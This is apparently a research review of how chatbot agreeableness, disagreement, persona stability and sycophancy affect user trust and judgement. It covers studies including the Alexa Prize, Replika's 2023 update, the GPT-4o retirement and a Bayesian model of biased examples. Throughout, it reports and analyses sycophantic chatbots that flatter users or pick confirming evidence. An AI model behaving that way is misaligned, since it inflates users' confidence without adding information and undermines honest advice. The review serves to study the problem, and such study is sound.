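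The Japanese results and the complaints about the high-personality agent suggest that human-likeness sometimes has drawbacks. For an overly agreeable agent, it may instead bring little benefit. In the imagined conflicts that Cheng and colleagues used, the warm style raised trust in the critical reply but not in the supportive one.

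## What happens when an agent disagrees

An agent can disagree kindly or rudely, once or constantly, and it can hold its position or give way. Most experiments vary several of these factors at once.

### Disagreement and disagreeableness

Disagreement is about the position an agent takes. Disagreeableness is about how it treats the user, and a disagreeable agent is cold, rude or dismissive whichever side it is on. Suppose a user writes, "I'm buying a used car from a neighbour. He seems honest, so I'll skip the inspection." An agent could reply in any of these ways:

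| | Agreeable manner | Disagreeable manner |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | "That makes sense. It's good to buy from someone you trust." | "Then skip it. You hardly need me to tell you that." |
| Disagrees | "He may well be honest, but he might not know about every fault. I'd still have it inspected." | "That's naive. Get it inspected." |

Suppose the user accepts the objection and books an inspection. An agent that had only this one objection might reply, "Good. Ask them to check the brakes." An agent that opposes everything has to find fault with the new plan too, perhaps by pointing out that inspections cost money and the neighbour might take offence. It ends up defending the idea it just criticised. Its position depends on the user's as completely as an overly agreeable agent's does, but it always takes the opposite side.

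The way a chatbot disagrees can change how people respond. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* describes an earlier experiment by Tanprasert and colleagues, who compared debate chatbots that argued persuasively with ones that argued to win. The persuasive chatbots made users reflect more on their own views, while the ones that argued to win made users strengthen their counterarguments. Some users also felt the chatbots were arguing for the sake of it.

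### One objection in a friendly chat

The largest test of occasional disagreement predates ChatGPT. It comes from the Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams built chatbots for users of Amazon's voice assistant. Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, describe Stanford University's entry, which chatted about harmless subjects such as animals, food and films. The team suspected that a bot needs to disagree occasionally to have "a convincing and individual personality", and tried three policies:

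- **Always agree.** If the user liked cats, so did the bot.
- **Listen, then disagree.** The bot first asked why the user liked cats. It then admitted that it wasn't a big fan, and gave a reason.
- **Disagree, then be persuaded.** The bot objected before it had heard the user's reason, and came round as soon as the user gave one.

Under all three policies, the bot then moved to a related subject, such as dogs, and agreed with whatever the user thought of it. The team counted a policy as successful if users said yes when the bot asked whether they wanted to keep sharing opinions.

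The team published the rates with their margins of error, but no sample sizes or significance tests. The sample sizes can be worked out, because the margins equal two standard errors. If p is the share of users who said yes, the number of answers is

n = 4p(1 − p) / margin²

For the third policy, this gives 4 × 0.527 × 0.473 / 0.0349², or about 820.

| Policy | Wanted to continue | Margin of error (points) | Implied number of answers | Planned share of users |
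|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 58.7% | ±0.9 | 13,100 | 50% |
| Listen, then disagree | 58.7% | ±1.3 | 5,900 | 30% |
| Disagree, then be persuaded | 52.7% | ±3.5 | 820 | 20% |

The third policy did 6 percentage points worse than constant agreement, a statistically significant difference (margin of error about 3.5 points, p ≈ 0.001). The first two policies were practically tied. With samples this large, the true difference between them is unlikely to be more than about 1.5 points either way.

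Disagreement may have done worse than the tie suggests, however. If everyone had stayed until the bot asked its question, the number of answers under each policy should have matched the planned shares. Based on the 13,100 answers under constant agreement, the second policy should have produced about 7,900 and the third about 5,200. Both fell short, the third by a long way. The team may have changed the shares during the test. But the bot also dropped the subject when a user replied in fewer than four words without signalling agreement. If an objection made more people go quiet, the rates leave them out because the bot never asked them the question.

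The poor result for the third policy has two possible explanations. The bot objected before it knew the user's reasons, which may have seemed presumptuous, and it then gave up its view as soon as the user replied, which may have made the view seem fake. A fourth policy, in which the bot listened, objected and was then persuaded, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The team also never asked users whether the bot seemed to have a personality, so the test didn't answer the question that prompted it. Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) repeat these figures in a paper on a later version of the bot, and they still had it disagree occasionally to keep users interested. The test suggests that people will put up with one well-timed objection to their taste in pets, but it can't show how they would react to an objection to their plans or conduct.

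### Opposition on every turn

The other extreme is an agent that always objects. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each student exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5. The opposing chatbot answered with lines such as "I understand, but I disagree, because...", and the reinforcing one with "I completely agree with you, because...". The balanced one gave one argument for the student's view and one against it.

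Students then rated their trust in the chatbot on a seven-point scale. The averages were 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. Few experiments include an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging agent together, and this one makes it possible to fill in the formula from the first section:

A − C = (A − N) + (N − C)

5.17 − 4.56 = (5.17 − 5.49) + (5.49 − 4.56)

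0.61 = −0.32 + 0.93

The agreeable chatbot scored 0.61 points higher on trust than the challenging one, but agreement did not raise trust. Compared with a balanced chatbot, the challenging one scored almost a full point lower and the agreeable one 0.32 points lower. Both of the challenging chatbot's gaps were statistically significant. The 0.32-point difference has a margin of error of about 0.42, so agreement may have lowered trust slightly or made no difference.

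Participants may have lost trust in the disagreeing chatbot partly because they judged it to be biased. The questionnaire asked whether the chatbot's advice seemed credible and objective, with no hidden agenda, and a chatbot that rejects every argument is plainly not objective. The reinforcing chatbot was just as one-sided, but its bias was probably harder to see. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes separate experiments in which participants tended to consider disagreeable chatbots highly biased and sycophantic ones unbiased.

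Students trusted the opposing chatbot less, but more of them changed their position after talking to it. Sixteen of 27 (59%) switched sides or became unsure, compared with 9 of 29 (31%) for the balanced chatbot and 9 of 27 (33%) for the reinforcing one. The paper's summary table describes the opposing chatbot's lead over both others as significant, but only the difference from the balanced chatbot was significant (p = 0.03), and it would not be after correcting for three comparisons. Students' comments also suggest that the opposing chatbot influenced them. Of the 14 who said it had helped them prepare for a discussion, 8 credited its logic or good reasoning.

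The chatbot's persistence also caused a problem that a single objection would have avoided. Two students complained that it changed its opinion, so it didn't come across as having a view of its own. Song and colleagues explain that it had to oppose whatever the student said, which meant it moved away when students moved towards its position. This doesn't quite fit one student's complaint that it "changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once", which sounds more like the Alexa bot that gave in at the first reply.

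Each student then had a text chat with a member of the research team, who argued against them and gradually worked towards a consensus. Students who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of the exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. Open disagreement stayed between 11% and 14% in all three groups, so there is little sign that the opposing chatbot made people more argumentative. The analysis treats the 502 exchanges as independent although they came from only 83 people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

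This second conversation also makes the trust ratings harder to interpret, because students gave them only after it had ended. By then, those in the opposing group had argued with two partners in a row, and irritation with the second may have lowered their ratings of the first. The topic matters too. Few students are likely to see their views on the effects of economic growth as part of their identity, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently when politics or religion is involved.

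### Challenges to a personal problem

Hall and Hart tested disagreement in conversations about relationship problems, in an article that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. Lee (2026) summarises the experiment in Korean in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"). Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour.

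People found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more detail, which Hall and Hart took as signs of greater mental effort. The default chatbot affected enjoyment and effort in much the same way as the validating one.

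Lee uses AI assistance in his writing, and his summary gives the direction of these differences but no averages or effect sizes to show how large they were. He writes in his opening summary that users of the challenging chatbot learned more, but his fuller description makes clear that this was their own impression. Nobody tested whether they understood their relationship better or made better decisions about it.

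Longer replies are also ambiguous. Someone told that their partner might have a point could write three paragraphs considering the partner's side or explaining why the partner is wrong. Both replies take effort and elaborate on the user's thoughts, but the second is counter-arguing, which is part of psychological reactance. Counting how often users brought up the other person's perspective would help distinguish the two kinds of reply.

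The similarity between the default and validating chatbots is the most useful result because it suggests that people find a challenging agent less appealing than the chatbots they already use. This fits the low ratings that Naveed and Fain found for their accuracy-focused agent. However, the default chatbot could have been slightly less appealing than the validating one without the experiment detecting it. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 146 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be about 0.23 standard deviations.

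Hall and Hart ask in their title whether AI encourages lax thinking or whether people's preference for validation makes it do so, and according to Lee, they lean towards the second answer. Their experiment shows that people prefer validation, but not that this preference produced the default chatbot's behaviour. Showing that would take evidence about how companies train their models. Lee also points out that people might come to trust a challenging chatbot over months of use, which a single conversation can't show.

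If the problem is a loss of validation, an agent might be able to validate the user without changing its position. One experiment that PsyPost describes separated the two main components of sycophancy. A one-sided choice of facts was mainly responsible for making people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation was mainly responsible for their enjoyment. An agent could therefore tell a user that it makes sense to feel hurt by a partner's silence, and then suggest reasons for the silence that have nothing to do with the user. These results suggest that this approach should preserve much of the enjoyment while giving the user a fairer picture, although the wrong kind of sympathy could still make the user feel more in the right.

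### How to word an objection

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, kept the disagreement constant and varied only its delivery. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine that they had made a sensible resolution and were about to break it. In one scenario, for example, a person with high blood pressure has decided to eat more healthily but now wants fast food. Participants told a chatbot about the plan, and it objected in one of three styles:

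- **Direct.** The chatbot ruled out the plan and ordered an alternative. For example, it told people not to use a hosepipe and to water their plants with a watering can.
- **Polite.** The chatbot made a suggestion and left the choice open, as in "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal".
- **Verbal leakage.** The chatbot seemed to let its real opinion slip and then corrected itself, as in "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle."

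Each participant went through two scenarios, one about their own life and one about a public matter such as voting or saving water. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales. The last row shows how often people wrote that they would change their plan.

| Outcome | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Feeling that one's freedom was under threat | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
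| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Attention and reflection | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Politeness clearly reduced reactance. The polite chatbot caused less anger than either of the others, and much less perceived threat than the direct one (d = 0.77). It was also the most persuasive, and three times as many people said they would change their plans after a polite objection as after a direct one. Some people who got the direct version became more determined to keep their plans. One participant said that it "made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that the chatbot was right.

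The direct chatbot had a second disadvantage, because the researchers had told it that it didn't need to give reasons. The other two were free to explain why a salad or a bus ride might be better. Some of the difference between "direct" and "polite" may therefore come from the reasons given rather than the tone. A blunt objection with a good reason, such as "Don't have the burger, your blood pressure is too high", might have done better.

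The evidence that politeness is boring is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants called the polite chatbot bland, generic and monotone, and one said they would probably just forget about it. But Cox and colleagues measured engagement only through such comments. Their closest rating scale measured whether the message grabbed people's attention and made them stop and think, and the three styles didn't differ significantly on it. Participants found the polite chatbot less surprising than the other two, but rudeness can also surprise people, and it surprised several who talked to the direct chatbot.

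Verbal leakage, an apparent slip of the tongue, divided people. Some compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend and liked that it held them to account. Others felt shamed, and one doubted that anything worded so strangely could be reliable. The style gave the chatbot some personality, but it made people feel about as angry and threatened as the direct style did. It was still more persuasive than the direct style, though again it had the advantage of giving reasons.

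Politeness can seem insincere. One participant felt that the polite chatbot had told them what it "thought" they wanted to hear, even though it had just objected to their plan. Others found it patronising. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people thought a polite exercise robot was friendly but sometimes disingenuous, and exercised harder with an impolite one. They also describe a technique that may avoid the problem, which is making a request directly and then adding that the other person is free to refuse. In the study they cite for this technique, people found it less threatening than a plain or polite request, and complied more often.

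The topic of the objection also matters. The direct chatbot was less persuasive about public matters than about participants' own lives (2.39 versus 2.84). One person said it "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". People may accept blunt advice about bedtimes because they are used to getting it from apps and doctors, but resent it on subjects they think are none of a chatbot's business.

All of these results come from an easy case for the agent. In every scenario, the chatbot reminded people of a goal they had supposedly set themselves, and the conversation ended before they could argue back. Politeness may work less well on a user who has no such goal or who thinks the agent is wrong. The experiment also had no agreeing chatbot, so it can't show whether people respond as well to a polite objection as to agreement. Results from the imagined conflicts that Cheng and colleagues used are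 somewhat encouraging, since warmth brought trust in a critical reply close to trust in a supportive one.

### Whether some users want a disagreeable agent

People sometimes say they want a blunter agent. A student in Bo and colleagues' machine-learning experiment would have preferred a rude chatbot, and some participants in Cox and colleagues' study wanted firmer objections than the polite ones their chatbot gave. One had expected it to "call out how bad it is" to look at a screen before bed.

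The participants were asking for honesty or firmness, and nothing in their remarks suggests that they were disagreeable themselves, so these comments don't show that disagreeable people would be happiest with a disagreeable agent. An agent can object firmly without contempt. When Rahman and Desai compared users' personalities with those of their agents, the match explained very little of how much people trusted an agent, and agreeableness was only one of the five traits they matched.

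Expectations may matter more than personality. Cox and colleagues cite evidence that people resist commanding language less if they have been led to expect an assertive agent. They suggest letting users choose at the start between a direct "coach" and a polite "assistant". Someone who chooses the coach has agreed to some pushback, so an objection is less likely to feel intrusive. However, the people who most need an objection may be the least likely to choose the coach.

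### How often an agent should object

The evidence best supports objecting politely, giving a reason and leaving the decision to the user, although no experiment has separated the effect of politeness from that of giving a reason. Weaker evidence, mainly from small talk with the Alexa bot, suggests that an agent should hear the user's reasons before objecting and not drop the objection at the first reply. An agent should still change its position when the user makes a good argument, though none of these experiments tested this.

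The evidence on frequency is weaker still. The table shows how often the agents objected in each experiment.

| Experiment | How often the agent objected | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa Prize bot | Never, or on one subject followed by agreement | When it objected and whether it gave way |
| Song and colleagues | Never, always, or with arguments on both sides | Praise-like agreement and apparent bias |
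| Hall and Hart | Validation or challenge, with a default for comparison | Probably how supportive it seemed |
| Cox and colleagues | Once in every conversation | Wording, and whether it gave reasons |

Only the Alexa test compared an occasional objection with none, and it didn't include an agent that objected more often. No study in the table tested several rates of objection, such as a tenth, a third or half of what users said, while keeping the agent's manner the same. Almost all of this evidence also comes from single conversations. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which included a challenging agent, is an exception.

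Even an experiment that varied the rate would miss something if it ignored whether the objections were justified. Suppose a user makes 100 claims and 30 of them are wrong. A discerning agent objects to 24 of the wrong claims and, by mistake, to 7 of the 70 correct ones. It objects 31 times in total, and its objections are justified in

24 / 31 ≈ 77%

of cases. When it agrees, the user is wrong only 6 times out of 69, or about 9%. Both its objections and its agreement tell the user something.

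An agent that objects to everything is right 30% of the time, the same rate at which the user makes mistakes, so its objections carry no information. The same is true of an agent that objects to 31 claims at random. It disagrees as often as the discerning agent, so a user who judged the two by how often they disagree couldn't tell them apart.

How often an agent should disagree also depends on the user. If an expert makes only 5 mistakes in 100 claims, the same discerning agent would object to 4 of them and to about 9 or 10 of the correct claims. Roughly 70% of its objections would be mistaken, and the expert would have good reason to find it annoying. To test whether users respond to this difference in accuracy, an experiment could give them agents that object equally often but are right at different rates, on questions where the users later learn the answers.

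## How a stable or changing persona affects trust

An agent can change its opinion in response to a good argument and still keep the same tone and character. A software update can instead make a chatty agent terse while leaving its advice much the same. Users might call both agents inconsistent, but a reversed opinion casts doubt on the agent's advice, while a new tone may only make the agent feel unfamiliar.

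### Three kinds of consistency

Suppose a user who works long hours asks an agent whether to get a puppy. The agent's persona could be inconsistent in three ways.

| Kind of consistency | What stays the same | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | The agent's positions, unless it learns something relevant | The agent advises against a puppy, then recommends one because the user sounds disappointed |
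| Manner | Tone, warmth and style | The agent is friendly about the puppy and curt about the vet's bills |
| Identity | The user's sense of dealing with the same agent over time | After an update, the agent has the same name but seems like a stranger |

An agent can stay warm while reversing its opinions. It might first say, "I can see how much you'd love a puppy, but ten hours alone is too long for one." If the user replies that they have already picked a name, it might answer, "What a lovely name! Puppies adapt to anything." Sun and Wang's praising adaptive agent also kept a steady manner while changing its stance. Users might not notice the reversal because they still seem to be talking to the same friendly adviser.

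An agent can follow a consistent rule and still have unstable opinions. The opposing chatbot in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, for example, has to switch sides when the user does. Song and colleagues suggest avoiding this by using several chatbots, each with its own fixed view.

They also argue that consistent opinions are critical to trust, but their evidence is thin. Only two of the opposing chatbot's 27 users complained that it was inconsistent. Suppose both gave it the lowest possible trust rating, 1, when they would otherwise have given 5.49, the balanced chatbot's average. That would have lowered the group's average by

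2 × (5.49 − 1) / 27 ≈ 0.33

or about a third of the 0.93-point gap between the two chatbots. Other students may have noticed the changes without mentioning them, but constant opposition probably explains more of the distrust.

Some users say they value consistency. A student interviewed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* said, "If it gives more consistent answers, you can trust it better." This makes sense for factual questions, because if two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, although consistent answers can also be wrong.

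Agents that play characters vary widely in how consistently they answer the same questions. *PICon* (2026) asked such agents the same introductory questions again in a new session. Average consistency scores were 0.92 for DeepPersona, 0.55 for the app Character.ai and 0.31 for a system named Consistent LLM. These scores don't measure how much inconsistency users notice or how much it reduces their trust.

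Parts of a persona can also contradict each other at a single moment. *Building Better AI Agents* (2024) calls this a lack of coherence, and uses "consistency" for whether a persona stays the same from turn to turn. In 2000 Katherine Isbister and Clifford Nass studied on-screen characters whose posture either matched or contradicted their words. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) summarises research on such mismatches, reporting that agents whose posture didn't fit their words could be less persuasive and leave people with a more negative attitude. People also found agents stranger and less trustworthy if they paired a human face with a synthetic voice, or a synthetic face with a human voice.

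A text chatbot can create a similar mismatch, even without posture, by writing "What a brilliant plan!" and then listing reasons why the plan will fail. If people react the same way, adding praise to an honest objection could make the objection less convincing.

### A computer that became more like its user

In *Adaptive Agents and Personality Change*, Moon and Nass (1996) found that people preferred a computer that changed to suit them over one that suited them from the start and stayed that way. They used a personality survey to select 44 dominant and 44 submissive people, who then worked on a task with a text-based computer over two rounds. As in Nass's earlier experiments, the computer's personality consisted only of its wording and how confident it sounded.

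The computer was dominant in both rounds, submissive in both, or dominant in one and submissive in the other. For a dominant person, the computer could therefore stay like them, become like them, become unlike them, or stay unlike them. The table gives the average ratings for the three versions that the paper compares, with about 22 people each.

| Outcome | Became similar | Similar throughout | Became dissimilar |
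|---|---|---|---|
| Social attraction | 6.06 | 5.12 | 5.91 |
| Intellectual attraction | 7.03 | 6.30 | 5.96 |
| Utility | 7.20 | 5.98 | 5.88 |
| Emotional satisfaction | 6.92 | 6.07 | 5.81 |

On all four measures, the computer that became similar to the user did better than the one that was similar throughout, and every difference was statistically significant. Both computers matched the user in the second round, so the preference must have come from the first round, when the preferred computer was a poor match. If people had simply added up the similarity they experienced, they would have preferred the computer that matched them in both rounds.

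Moon and Nass had predicted this result from gain-loss theory, which the psychologists Aronson and Linder proposed in 1965. According to the theory, people respond more strongly to someone whose behaviour becomes more or less rewarding than to someone whose behaviour stays equally rewarding. A compliment from a teacher who is hard to please can mean more than the tenth compliment from one who praises everybody. The theory also predicts that people will react badly when a reward is withdrawn, and the computer that became dissimilar did score significantly lower than the one that became similar on three of the four measures.

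Social attraction was the exception. Both computers that changed scored close to 6, whether they became more or less similar to the user, while the one that stayed similar scored 5.12. Perhaps any change made the computer more interesting to interact with, but only a change towards the user made it seem more useful and intelligent. This is only a guess, because the paper reports no test of the difference between the computer that became dissimilar and the one that stayed similar.

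Users of Stanford's Alexa bot were less willing to continue the conversation when it objected and was then persuaded than when it always agreed. By contrast, gain-loss theory implies that people value agreement less when it is immediate and constant, so an agent that first expresses doubts and then agrees should be more appealing.

One possible explanation is that Moon and Nass's computer changed its manner over two rounds, whereas the Alexa bot gave up an opinion after one reply. People often become more relaxed or more forceful as they get used to someone, and they aren't expected to justify this as they would a change of opinion. The computer's change of manner also wasn't a response to anything the user had said, so there was little sign that it was meant to please.

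The two tests differ in too many other ways to confirm this. In one, participants rated a computer after a laboratory task, while the other took place in casual chats. Moon and Nass also didn't measure trust. Their nearest measures, utility and intellectual attraction, are closer to perceived competence than to willingness to rely on the computer.

The paper advises designers to make computers grow more like their users, but its evidence doesn't fully support this advice. It doesn't report how people rated the computer that was unlike them throughout, and the experiment lasted only one session. An agent can't keep becoming more similar to its user for months, and gain-loss theory suggests the appeal would fade once the change stopped.

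### Letting users change the personality

Users may also react differently to a change they made themselves. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a GPT-4.1 chatbot with eight personality sliders. These were decency, engagement, profoundness, vibrancy, instability, neuroticism, subservience and serviceability (roughly, helpfulness).

Each person had three conversations of six turns, one for each type of support:

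- **Informational.** They talked about coping with a stressful deadline.
- **Emotional.** They talked through a nightmare in which a giant talking sandwich chased them around their old school.
- **Appraisal.** They worked out how to lead a team with one idle member and another with strong, conflicting ideas.

Participants set all the sliders before each conversation and could then move one after every turn. The researchers grouped the final settings into profiles, which they named with ChatGPT's help. In the nightmare conversation, 58% of people ended with a "Highly Capable Supportive Partner", which was high in decency, engagement, profoundness and serviceability. In the team problem conversation, 58% ended with a plainer "Stable Reliable Helper". In the deadline conversation, 47% ended with a lively supportive partner and 38% with a "Calm Reliable Assistant", which was low on most traits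 except serviceability.

People therefore wanted different manners for different tasks, and an agent with a fixed manner would have suited some tasks badly. But they rarely adjusted engagement or decency during the conversations, which suggests that they wanted these traits to stay the same while others varied.

The subservience slider is the closest to overly agreeable behaviour. In all of the most common final profiles, serviceability averaged at least 3.5 out of 5, while subservience averaged below 3.5. Most people seem to have wanted a helpful agent but not a servile one. However, one participant in the team task turned to subservience, vibrancy and decency after finding the chatbot so harsh that it affected "how I see my team and my ability to lead".

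Average trust rose by 0.28 points, from 3.57 before the study to 3.85 afterwards (95% interval for the gain 0.15 to 0.40). This doesn't show that adjustable personalities increase trust. The first rating was about automated agents in general, while the second was about this chatbot, which people had just found pleasant to use. The study also had no group that used a chatbot with a fixed personality. A quarter of the participants said that moving the personality sliders had little effect, so for them the personality may have been nearly fixed. Comparing their trust with the other participants' would have been informative, though it couldn't replace a control group.

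### Replika's 2023 update

The company that runs a commercial agent usually decides when its persona changes. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject".

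In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Of 100 posts that software had classified as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika and 40 described losing it altogether, although the app and the accounts still worked.

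Upset users probably post more, so these figures can't show how the average user felt. They also can't separate reactions to a change of identity from reactions to losing a feature people had paid for. The researchers therefore ran experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update and rated their reactions on 100-point scales.

In one experiment, 320 people imagined that their AI companion either stayed the same or turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. The average mourning rating was 8.5 when the companion stayed the same and 50.6 when it turned cold. It was 39.0 when the companion turned cold but the company offered to restore the old one. Replika made such an offer in March 2023 to people who had signed up before February.

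When nothing had changed, the offer had the opposite effect, raising mourning from 8.5 to 16.2. De Freitas and colleagues suspect it made people wonder whether the update had altered something they couldn't see. If so, telling users they can go back may weaken their confidence that the agent is still the same.

Another experiment, with 302 people, tested two updates that made the companion more capable. After one, it understood language better. After the other, it could talk to thousands of people at once and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them.

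| Imagined update | Sense of a changed identity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Understands language better | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| Talks to thousands and loves hundreds | 57.2 | 40.0 |

An update that improved the companion's language skills raised the sense that its identity had changed by 27 points, but raised mourning by only 7.5. An update that had it share its love with hundreds of others raised the sense of changed identity by 39 points and mourning by 26. The second update's effect was about 1.4 times as large on perceived identity, but about 3.5 times as large on mourning. People seem able to accept a somewhat different companion if the relationship survives.

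De Freitas and colleagues attribute mourning mainly to the loss of the companion's identity, and their mediation analyses support this. But the figures above suggest that damage to the relationship also matters independently. Imagined reactions may also differ from real ones. The researchers argue that a stable identity builds trust because users can predict how the companion will react, but they didn't measure trust, and mourning is not the same as distrust.

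Research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person after an illness has found that changes in morality and personality matter more than changes in memory. If people judge agents the same way, an agent that reversed its moral opinions to suit the user could seem to lose its identity, even if it remembered every conversation.

### What users lost with GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Between those dates, ChatGPT could also switch models mid-conversation if the topic was sensitive or emotional, so its manner could change just when a user was confiding in it.

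Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or a source of comfort, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user compared the switch to "meeting a new person". Another, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

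These users missed a particular persona, but others seem to have missed being treated agreeably. One accused GPT-5 of "ignoring user emotions, and even daring to make demands", a complaint that someone who had never used GPT-4o could have made. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, reports that users also called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", but disputes that the models had become less empathetic. If that is right, users may have been reacting to a less familiar or less flattering style.

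A larger study can't show which loss mattered more. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its responses. Of the posts about style, 42% also mentioned trust or the relationship.

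None of Wu's categories covers agreeableness alone. A user who missed GPT-4o's "empathy" might have meant that the model understood them or that it always took their side, and both would fall under style in Wu's scheme. The category for relationships likewise combines trust in the agent with affection for it. Trust in OpenAI is separate from trust in the agent, and posts about how the company handled the dispute formed the largest theme, at 15% of posts with interpretable content.

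Both studies describe committed protesters. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each, and people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu also sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model they were about.

The switch to GPT-5 took away a familiar persona and some agreeableness on the same day, so the two losses are hard to separate. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues point out that OpenAI's release notes presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic and using fewer emojis. Users also lost the freedom to choose. In Lai's sample, 31% of posts that explicitly complained of losing that choice made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. They were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment (15% versus 14%). Only 72 posts made the complaint explicitly, but the pattern suggests that some of the anger was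 about OpenAI's decision rather than GPT-5's personality.

If users mainly missed the agreeableness, newcomers should have found GPT-5 as disappointing as long-standing users did. If they mainly missed the persona, long-standing users should also have disliked an equally agreeable replacement with a different persona. The posts allow neither comparison. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues come closer to separating the two explanations. Mourning rose by 42 points when a companion turned cold, but by only 7.5 when it changed but stayed as affectionate. This suggests that losing warmth hurts much more than losing familiarity. However, the cold companion rejected its user altogether, which is far harsher than disagreeing with them, and none of the experiments tested a companion that stayed affectionate but became less agreeable.

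Users disagree about what makes an agent the same one after a change. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) concludes from earlier research that keeping a service running and preserving its data doesn't settle whether the agent is the same. In the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), some people moved their companions to GPT-5, and one recommended writing instructions for a customised version. For these users, the right manner may have been enough to make the companion the same. Another user was grieving because their companion was "nothing like themselves on GPT-5".

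One member of the community reported that GPT-5 had replied that it wasn't the same companion. This is poor evidence of whether the companion was the same, because an agreeable chatbot could give that answer to a user who fears their companion is gone and the opposite answer to one who hopes it is still there.

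## How agreement changes users' confidence and judgement

A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear can make them more confident in a business plan or a theory about an illness without adding any information. People treat a second opinion as evidence, but a chatbot's opinion adds little evidence when it depends on the user's own, even if it comes with examples and facts.

### Why fitting examples mislead even careful users

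Batista and Griffiths argue that an agreeable agent can mislead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly. Suppose a user sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and wants to find the rule behind them. She considers two rules equally likely: the numbers go up by two, or they can be any even numbers. She tells the agent she suspects the first rule, and it gives her another sequence that obeys the hidden rule: 8, 10, 12.

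If the first rule is true, every valid sequence goes up in twos. If the second is true, suppose that only a quarter of valid sequences do. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, her confidence in the first rule should rise to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.80

and a second example that fits should raise it to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25²) ≈ 0.94

This is correct if the agent chose its examples without regard to her guess. But if it picked sequences that go up in twos because she had mentioned that rule, it would have found some under either rule. Each example is then certain under both, and her confidence should be

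0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.50

Her confidence in her guess should still be 50% after twenty such examples. Her arithmetic was sound, and the agent told her nothing false. Her only mistake was treating the examples as independent of her guess. Batista and Griffiths stress that users can make this mistake without wishful thinking.

They also prove that such an agent brings users as a group no closer to the truth. In their model, people propose each rule as often as they believe it, so half would propose the first rule here and half the second. Everyone who proposes the first gets a fitting example and ends up 80% confident in it. For those who propose the second, the agent picks from all even sequences. A quarter of them happen to see one that goes up in twos, which also leaves them 80% confident in the first rule, and the rest rule it out. The average confidence in the first rule is then

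0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0) = 0.5

which is where it started, whichever rule is true. An impartial agent would have moved the average to 80% if the first rule was true and to 20% if it was false.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this with the number game described in the first section, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. In Wason's version, people proposed their own sequences and mostly chose ones that fitted their guess. In Batista and Griffiths's version, an agent built on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even, so someone who wrongly guessed "goes up in twos" could see many examples without discovering the mistake.

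The table shows how many participants had found the rule after two sequences from the agent, and how much their confidence had changed, in points out of 100.

| How the agent chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default, without instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

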